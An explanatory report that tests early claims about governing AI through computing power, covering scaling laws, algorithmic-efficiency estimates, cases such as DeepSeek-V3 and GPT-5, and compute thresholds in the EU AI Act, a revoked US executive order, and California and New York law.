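# Which early claims about governing AI through computing power held up

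## What compute governance is, and the four claims to be tested

Compute governance means governing artificial intelligence (AI) by monitoring and restricting computing power, or compute. A government might restrict exports of certain processors, require developers to report any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, or keep a register of who owns the largest data centres. The approach relies on the fact that companies need thousands of specialised chips to build the most capable AI systems, and chips are easier to find, count and withhold than ideas. Researchers developed it into a policy programme between about 2018 and 2024. The programme rested mainly on four claims: that the compute used to train a model indicates how dangerous the model can be, that outsiders can detect large training runs, that engineers could build controls into the chips within a few years, and that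 the small number of firms able to make such chips gives their home countries lasting leverage.

### How a model is trained and run

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters (or weights). In a training run, the computer passes data through the network, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The size of a run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, where each operation is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Developers usually then improve the model with more training, which typically takes much less compute than the main run.

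Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. One answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute that training used, but a popular product gives so many answers that together they use more than training did. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that most AI compute already went to inference. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing rules on compute are based on the assumption that a model gains its abilities during one long, expensive computation in one place, and they typically make no assumptions about inference.

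An AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor for this kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a common one, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations per second. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calculated how many such chips past and projected training runs would need. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which ten H100s could perform in a year. A run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 4,000 H100s for a year. These figures assume that every chip always runs at its full rated speed. Sastry and colleagues assumed 30 per cent of full speed in their own cost estimate, and at that rate the larger run would need more than 13,000 chips for a year.

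Developers do not want to wait a year, so they use more chips for weeks or months. A large model's parameters do not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a slice of the model and exchanges results with the others over fast links during training. Chips networked in this way form a cluster. Amazon's cloud business announced one with 20,000 H100s, and Sastry and colleagues calculated that its servers would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

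### Why compute, and not data, algorithms or talent

A developer also needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, so once somebody publishes them, anyone can copy them almost for free without leaving less for others. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A chip has finite throughput, and nobody else can use the capacity that one party is using. Talent is scarce too, but it is hard to measure (citation counts are a poor unit), and civil liberties rightly limit what a government may do to control where people work and what they think about.

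Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, summed up the contrast in four properties. Compute is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a large data centre with a heavy power supply. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because chips can be counted and have measurable speeds. And it comes from a concentrated supply chain, in which a few firms dominate several steps: at the time of writing, the Taiwanese firm TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch firm ASML alone sold the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that TSMC prints them with, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. They then graded the inputs to AI, and the trained model that comes out,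 on each property:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These grades are judgements, and the last column matters as much as the first. A trained model scores low on detectability because it is a file that can be copied, stolen or published, and then run on far less hardware than its training took. The case for governing compute is therefore mostly a case for acting before or during training. Sastry and colleagues likewise argue that rules on deployment alone could not prevent the most severe harms.

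Two of the properties are also narrower than their names suggest. Excludability depends on who possesses the chip, so a government that licenses exports can exclude a buyer only until the sale. After that, the buyer decides who can use the chip. Quantifiability is strongest for hardware, but legal thresholds depend on the compute that went into a particular model, and Sastry and colleagues note in a footnote that the ways of measuring this are "not yet fully standardized".

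### The four claims and their authors

Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, was among the first to argue that AI could be governed through computing power. He wrote that hardware and its production are "more centralized, more able to be monitored" than software and data. He expected export controls and trade policy to play a significant role, and they did. He also warned that this advantage "may not be permanent", because methods that learn from fewer examples could reduce the need for compute, and dependence on hardware might push researchers to find them.

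The leverage claim came next. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) wrote that if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all refused to sell China the manufacturing equipment, China would find it "nearly impossible" to build advanced chip factories, or to keep its existing ones running, "for the foreseeable future". They also recommended that these countries keep selling China finished chips for peaceful commercial use, so that Chinese factories would not gain that business. In October 2022, the United States instead restricted both the most AI-relevant chips and the advanced equipment. By 2024, Sastry and colleagues were cautioning that cutting China off strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement.

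Shavit made an early version of the detection claim in March 2023, writing that large training runs need so many specialised chips that they leave a "large physical and logistical footprint". But he cautioned that training a beneficial model looks the same from outside as training one for criminal use, since both need the same hardware. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips had also already been sold, many without the security features that his monitoring scheme required, and he conceded that these chips set a minimum size below which the scheme could not reliably catch a run. He presented the scheme as a high-level design with open problems. A year later, Sastry and colleagues made the claim more boldly, calling the largest clusters "highly detectable and thereby governable", but they also qualified it. They noted that an owner might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial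 site, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are in it, so detecting data centres and detecting training runs need separate evidence.

The threshold claim is the most carefully worded of the four. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued for regulating models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that pose severe risks to public safety, because nobody could reliably predict which models would. Compute served as a proxy for those capabilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) later explained that governments would do better to regulate capabilities directly, but people often learn what a model can do only after its training or even its release, whereas compute is known earlier. In May 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) called thresholds "currently the best tool for identifying potentially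 risky models", though insufficient alone and one tool among many. A month later, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) was blunter, calling training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and saying regulators should not use it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

The claim can be read strongly, to mean that the number of FLOP measures how dangerous a model is, or modestly, to mean that it identifies which models should be examined more closely. Most of the early authors held the modest view. Even that can prove wrong, if dangerous models fall below the threshold or if so many harmless ones fall above it that the closer examination becomes a formality.

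The chip claim is the only one of the four with a schedule. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a security module on every high-end AI chip that would stop the chip from working without valid software and, where the rules required one, a current licence. They estimated that leading firms could develop the missing pieces with "as little as 18 months" of technical effort, or as much as four years. They also said that existing security features would need hardening before anyone relied on them against an attacker with physical access to the chip, and that development and deployment together would most likely take years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites the same report for an estimate that it would take a further four years for such chips to become widespread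 enough to matter.

The date of each claim affects how much credit it can earn. Only Hwang's work and Khan and Flynn's came before the controls of October 2022. Shavit, CNAS, and Sastry and colleagues all refer to those controls as existing policy, and CNAS reported that smuggling was already under way. The threshold papers of 2024 likewise followed a US executive order of October 2023 that set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. By then, it was an observation that governments would use compute to govern AI, but claims about how well this would work and for how long were still forecasts.

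### A property is not a practice

The claim that clusters are visible is separate from the claim that governments will look at them and act on what they see, and each needs its own evidence. Sastry and colleagues made this distinction when they wrote that society could monitor and restrict compute "should it choose to do so". Much of the later disagreement about whether compute governance works comes from people overlooking that condition.

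Compute is quantifiable, but Ansari found in his survey that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them. The American reporting rule ended in January 2025, when a new administration revoked the executive order, even though the clusters it covered were still just as easy to count.

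Governments can also act firmly on a property of compute that turns out to be weak, for instance by enforcing a compute threshold that no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

### Held, failed or untested

Four verdicts cover the possible outcomes.

- *Held as stated*: events match the claim in its authors' own wording, hedges included.
- *Held under conditions*: the claim is true only where some further circumstance obtains that its authors left out or played down. A method that recognises training runs when the data centre's owner cooperates, and not otherwise, would belong here.
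- *Failed*: the circumstances that the claim required came about, and the result did not follow.
- *Untested*: those circumstances never came about, or nobody has gathered the evidence that would decide the matter.

The distinction between failed and untested claims needs the most care, because several of the claims are conditional forecasts. Khan and Flynn forecast what would happen if three countries withheld equipment. If one of the three keeps selling, Chinese progress does not refute the forecast, nor does Chinese stagnation confirm it. If China can buy some kinds of machine but not others, the forecast can be tested only for the kinds it cannot buy. Similarly, the CNAS estimate of 18 months refers to work by leading chip firms. If no firm starts the work, the passing of 18 months does not show whether the estimate was right.

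This rule could excuse almost any failed forecast, since an advocate can always say that nobody tried the policy properly. The rule therefore has two limits. The condition must appear in the original text, so excuses added after the event do not count. And if governments or firms never meet a condition, that is a finding about practice. This matters because most of the early authors were recommending that governments use compute, as well as describing what it would allow, and a recommendation is worth less if the people it addresses cannot or will not carry it out.

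## Does training compute predict what a model can do?

A compute threshold is useful only if the compute used to train a model indicates what the model can do. This could mean that the most capable models at any given time are the ones trained with the most compute. It could also mean that a given amount of compute always produces roughly the same capability, so that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 can do about what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could do in 2023. The first claim is enough for a regulator who wants to find this year's leading models. A fixed threshold written into law depends on the second, unless someone keeps revising the number.

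*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a ban on training above a compute threshold would work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and any model a developer can train below the threshold remains harmless. Barnett expects thresholds to erode, although he would like them to last. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development.

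### What scaling laws predict

The case for the premise begins with scaling laws. In its main training run, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes by the same method and found that the error falls along a power law as compute rises:

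error = k × C^(−b)

Here C is the training compute, and k and b are constants fitted to the results. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11 per cent, however large the model already was. The relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a developer can train a few small models cheaply and extend the line to estimate the loss of a very large one.

Hoffmann and colleagues refined the formula in 2022 by separating the size of the model from the amount of data:

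L = F + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. F is the loss that would remain however much compute was used, and the other letters are fitted constants. If α were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the middle term but leave the data term unchanged, so a developer gets the most from a budget by raising both N and D together. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, so the compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D.

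### Why a smooth loss does not fix a task score

Loss is an average over every token in a body of text, and most tokens are ordinary words. A model can lower its loss by getting better at many things while making no progress on one kind of problem, but regulators care about particular abilities.

Researchers usually measure an ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes the link between loss and benchmark score as an S-curve, in which the score barely moves at first as the loss falls, then climbs steeply, then levels off. How much a given improvement in loss raises the score therefore depends on where the model is on the curve. Forecasters can locate the curve well only after some models have started to climb it, which makes it hard to predict a dangerous ability that no model yet has.

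The jump is sharper for tasks with many steps. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right and succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time, it finishes the task 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it finishes 60 per cent of the time.

Task scores can be predicted to some extent. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compared several formulas for extrapolating scores from smaller runs to larger ones, and counted a formula as successful if its average error stayed below 10 per cent. A simple power law that predicts the score directly from compute was the most reliable. Two-stage methods, which first predict the loss and then convert it into a score, were less robust. But a developer making these predictions knows its own method and data, while a regulator has to compare models from different companies with different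 methods.

### Does more compute mean a better model at a given time?

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tests the ranking claim on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The three MIT researchers collected each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. They then split the differences in score into parts due to compute, release period, developer, and factors specific to each model.

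Compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45 per cent among the 122 from ten major developers. The features of individual models accounted for 47 per cent in the full sample. Even after the researchers allowed for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into score 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. Training compute is therefore a poor guide to which of two randomly chosen models is better.

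Training compute is a much better guide to performance among the top-scoring models. The best-scoring model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, took about 10^23.9 FLOP to train and scored 30 per cent after a correction for guessing. The best of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, took an estimated 10^27.6 FLOP and scored 85 per cent. In the researchers' regression, a tenfold increase in compute raises a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. At that rate, the 5,000-fold increase between these two models would by itself have raised the score by more than it actually rose.

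The figure for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's estimate, since OpenAI did not publish one. Even if it were ten times too high, compute would still explain most of the gain in the regression, and Mertens and colleagues got broadly the same result when they dropped all such estimates. More seriously, they left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data do not record how much compute those models use to answer. When they added ten of them, progress among the top models depended less on scale, although scale remained the largest factor.

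Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found a similar pattern using a different method. From about 7,000 versions of models, they estimated the score that only the top 2 per cent exceed at each level of compute, and this score rose steadily with compute. Among models that had completed only their main training run, larger ones quite often scored lower than smaller ones. Compute is therefore a better predictor of how good a model can become than of how good a particular model is. Three underlying dimensions accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores, and only one of them clearly rose with compute.

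Newer models are usually also larger, so the effect of compute is hard to separate from that of release date. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) extracted the main common factor behind scores on many benchmarks and found that release date alone explained about half of its variation. For the 58 models with known compute, adding compute to release date explained no more of this variation, probably because the two overlap. A study that pools several years without adjusting for date can therefore credit compute with gains that came from better methods.

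### How fast the fixed mark moves

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given capability. It improves when developers find better designs, better training settings or better data. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls r-fold each year, a tenfold fall takes 12 × log(10) ÷ log(r) months. For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, the published rates imply the following:

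| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 59 months | 4 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 4 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The standard 3-fold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which covered 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the main run on large amounts of text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at this rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. The price of the same chip performance also falls about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of training an equally capable model falls faster than the FLOP it needs.

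Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), researchers at the research organisation Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, estimated the 6-fold rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. To separate compute from better methods, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe. They attributed whatever compute could not explain to better methods. The three generations gave rates of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold, and the full range of uncertainty ran from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

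The highest rates are from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The estimate includes gains from training after the main run, and its trend is fitted to the models that were most efficient at each date. It describes how little compute a later developer needs to match a level that someone else has already reached. Later developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would inflate the estimate. At 60-fold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would in two years take less than a tenth of the compute that GPT-3 used in 2020, so it is hard to believe the top of the range could last long.

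At the other end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. Much of the gap between this and the other rates may come from what each counts. Gundlach's method leaves out better data, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by Anson Ho in February 2026, suggests may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Ho also warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, which is narrower than the spread of the studies' estimates.

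*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach's group, reports experiments suggesting that many efficiency gains appear only at large scale. Two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the rebalancing of model size against data that followed Hoffmann's formula. If that is right, a rate measured on ever-larger models overstates how much algorithmic progress helps someone with a small cluster. This is the best argument that compute thresholds will go out of date slowly.

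Direct observation still shows that the training compute needed to reach a given capability is falling. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro. The compute needed fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP, and almost 8,000-fold when they included smaller developers.

Zhang and colleagues found more stability. They fitted their upper limit to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models above the limit stayed within two percentage points of what they expected. But most periods were only three months long, and at a 3-fold yearly rate the compute needed falls by only about a quarter in that time, a drop the test could easily miss. More persuasively, the old limits also held for 2,400 other models released up to March 2026, except in mathematics.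 Small models apparently cannot easily make up for their size on tests of knowledge.

By contrast, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 3 per cent at the start of their data to 94 per cent at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. Part of both gains may come from training models of the same size on more data, which uses more compute. But anyone relying on a fixed compute threshold would expect a model of this size to do far worse on the mathematics problems.

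The claim that a fixed amount of training compute corresponds to a given level of ability does not hold in general. Sastry and colleagues expected this problem, and their 2024 paper listed algorithmic progress among the limits on what compute governance could achieve. How fast the compute needed for an ability falls depends on the ability, and nobody has published comparable measurements for those that worry regulators most, such as help with biological weapons.

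### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model and reported that training it took about 2.8 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At 10^15 operations per second, that comes to 10^25 FLOP if every chip always ran at full speed, or about 3 × 10^24 at the 30 per cent of full speed that Sastry and colleagues assumed. The formula from the scaling laws, which does not depend on chip speed, gives a similar figure. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 6 × N × D is 3.3 × 10^24.

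V3's efficiency gain was well within the range of published rates, though many commentators took it as proof that large amounts of compute no longer mattered. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly six times as much as V3. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls 3-fold a year, it falls almost 7-fold in 21 months. V3 also beat the original GPT-4 on standard benchmarks, which puts it somewhat ahead of that trend. Mertens and colleagues found nothing exceptional about DeepSeek, whose models used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while Microsoft's were about 60 times as efficient. DeepSeek's total also leaves out the research and trial runs before the final run, so it understates how much compute a company needs to produce such a model.

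GPT-5 is a harder case because it doesn't fit a ranking by training compute. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. It didn't publish the training compute of either model, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. Their average slope implies that a gain of that size from compute alone would take about 28 times as much compute, and the slopes for the separate Llama generations imply 16 to about 100 times.

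The ranking had already slipped before that. The small reasoning model o1-mini, which OpenAI released five months before GPT-4.5, scores 2.16 at its high setting. Epoch AI attributed GPT-5's lower compute to OpenAI's choice to improve a smaller model with more training after the main run, because that was faster than building a larger one. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again, and if it does, the ranking may recover. The ranking claim has held when models come from the same period and their developers train and run them in similar ways. Leading developers now publish little about the compute behind their newest models, so outsiders can seldom check whether those conditions hold.

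### Compute outside the main run

GPT-5 and o1-mini both relied heavily on reinforcement learning after pre-training. In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. DeepSeek reports that turning V3 into a reasoning model, R1, needed only about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5 per cent of what V3 had taken. R1 solved about 80 per cent of the problems on a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with about 39 per cent for V3. Even a threshold that counted every operation would put R1 only about 5 per cent above V3. The effect depends on the task, though. Zhang and colleagues found that models fresh from pre-training were already close to the upper limit on MMLU-Pro but well below it in mathematics and in following instructions.

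Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. A model's answers tend to improve, up to a point, as it works longer on a problem, so the same trained model can have different capabilities at different settings. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 from the earlier trend would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, and that every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model.

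*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests estimating capability from a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. This would probably track capability better than training compute alone, but a regulator could not apply it in advance. Training compute is fixed when training ends, but inference compute depends on how long each user lets the model run. Barnett points out that if a model becomes dangerous only with very large amounts of inference, its user may need a large cluster, which a government that monitors large clusters would already be watching.

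Distillation makes it unclear which compute to count, because a small model trained on the outputs of a large one picks up abilities that would have taken far more compute to learn from ordinary text. The model at the end of the 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues measured, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, is an example. Nvidia cut down a model with 15 billion parameters and trained the remaining 4 billion on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. By the formula, that second stage took about 10^21.4 FLOP, which matches the figure in the study. The study's figure therefore leaves out the compute that went into the original, so part of the apparent gain in efficiency comes from compute that Nvidia had already used on another model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason.

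A regulator could count the larger model's compute towards the smaller one's total, but only if the developer disclosed which larger model it had used. Distillation also depends on a capable model already existing. The first developer to reach a new level of capability usually needs a lot of compute, so a threshold has a fair chance of covering that developer. Later developers who train on that model's outputs can stay far below the same threshold.

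## Have legal compute thresholds picked out the dangerous models?

Several governments have written compute thresholds into law because developers know the size of a training run before they know what the model can do. However, the capability developers can get from a given number of FLOP keeps rising. A threshold works if nearly all dangerous models lie above it and governments revise it often enough to keep them there.

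### The numbers in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first legal compute threshold. Companies had to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including how they protected its parameters and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23. These models are far smaller than language models, but some might still help a person design a harmful organism. President Trump revoked the order on taking office on 20 January 2025 (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). The first models that Epoch AI estimates were trained with more than 10^26 operations, such as xAI's Grok 3, were released the following month. Some developers may have had to report models still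 in training, but the main threshold probably never covered a model that the public could use.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, set its main threshold ten times lower. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the "systemic" risks it poses, and report serious incidents. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. It may contest the classification, but only by arguing from what the model can do, as the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge explains. The Commission can also apply the classification to a model below the threshold, and its guidance on AI agents mentions autonomy and tool use as factors that can decide a model's classification.

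A lower threshold determines whether a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. The draft had set it at 10^22, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The same guide adds that a narrow model, such as one that only transcribes speech, stays outside the rules however much compute it took. The Commission's experts looked at eight small reference models, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, so the threshold falls within the range of their sample.

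In California, Senate Bill 1047 began in February 2024 with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed also required the compute to cost more than $100 million, and it separately covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. All developers of such models must publish basic information about them and report critical safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of their affiliates, must also publish a framework for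 managing catastrophic risks.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same 10^26 threshold and a $100 million test of compute costs. Unusually, that version's definition also covered models distilled from a frontier model for more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law and replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue test. Illinois' SB 315 also includes a revenue test.

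| Law | Compute line (FLOP) | Further test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (indicative) | Can generate language, or images or video from text | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 (presumption) | Developer can rebut; Commission can designate others | In force |
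| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |

### Pressure to move the European figure

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which does not need the full legislative procedure. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies, the MLex reporter Luca Bertuzzi wrote in July 2025 (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Another group of researchers, whom Ansari cites, recommended 10^26 and a regular review.

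In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relays MLex's account of an internal note, reports that the Commission had lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk, which it would use to designate dangerous models below the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update and that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold in the coming months.

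The threshold appears not to have changed during the year. An amending regulation in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The AI Board, where member states' representatives advise on the Act, met on 18 November, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions no change to the threshold in its account of the meeting.

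Two trends are making the 10^25 FLOP threshold obsolete, one suggesting that it should be raised and the other that it should be lowered. Ansari estimates that training compute for leading systems doubles about every six months. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, so at that pace a leading run in September 2026 would take 128 times as much, or 2.6 × 10^27. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 3-fold a year, matching GPT-4 would take only about 4 × 10^23 by then. The threshold is now far below the compute used in the largest runs and far above the compute needed to match GPT-4. Raising it would spare many developers whose models are no longer remarkable, but it would also widen the range in which a newly dangerous model could escape notice. The governments that asked for a higher threshold were thinking about the burden on companies.

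### What counts, and who checks

The AI Act's threshold counts the compute used to improve a model before its release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. SB 53's threshold counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Neither law counts the compute a finished model uses to answer, so a reasoning model has the same total whether it works on a problem for a second or an hour.

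Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer can estimate the total from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the hours they ran, their rated speed and the average share of that speed they reached. It can also count operations from the model's design and the amount of data, as in the formula 6 × N × D. Either way, the estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent. For DeepSeek-V3, the reported chip-hours at full speed come to the European threshold, while the count from its design gives a third of that. An inspector who knew how many chips DeepSeek had used and for how long, but not how efficiently they ran, could not tell whether V3 had crossed the threshold.

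A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes responsible for the result as its provider only if it changes the model significantly. The law firm Skadden (2025) reports that the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used a third of the original model's compute. An outside company that used DeepSeek's recipe to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1 would have needed about 5 per cent of V3's compute, well below that threshold, even though R1 solved twice the share of competition mathematics problems that V3 did. The rule for distilled models is somewhat stricter, because a smaller variant still counts as general-purpose if the larger model it came from did, according to Technology's Legal Edge.

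Pistillo and colleagues made the clearest early legal case for using compute as a measure. They described training compute as objective, quantifiable, "capable of being estimated before training", and verifiable afterwards. The evidence supports most of this, as long as the developer does the measuring. Developers do plan large runs in advance, and two honest engineers would produce similar totals. Reinforcement learning has made the advance estimate less certain, because a developer can decide how much to do after seeing the pre-trained model. xAI indicated in July 2025 that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, so a total taken at the end of pre-training would have been about half the final one. An error of that size matters only for models close to a threshold.

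There is much less evidence that outsiders can verify a developer's compute total. Governments still rely on developers' own figures and have no technical way to check whether a developer has reported every relevant run. Ansari credits Executive Order 14110 with showing that compute reporting is administratively workable, but nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company wanted to cheat.

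The EU now has legal powers that it could use to check developers' compute figures. On 29 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety and security and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data. It lists no request about compute totals. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, but testing a model would not show how much compute went into it. In November, an open letter from several European policy groups, which Uuk summarises, complained that the heaviest duties still depend on what developers themselves declare. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results.

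### Sorting models by compute and by danger

To check whether a threshold has picked out the dangerous models, we need to know each model's training compute and whether it is dangerous. No authority keeps an official list of dangerous models, so the best substitute is the developers' own determinations under their published safety policies.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classes a model as High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and as Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI first treated a product as High for biological and chemical risk when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and it did the same for GPT-5 a month later. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks, according to the model's system card. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the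 Critical level for cyberattacks.

Anthropic has its own thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers substantial help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 covers novel weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had the ability CB-1 now describes, and it applied stronger safeguards. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had not crossed CB-2, although Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

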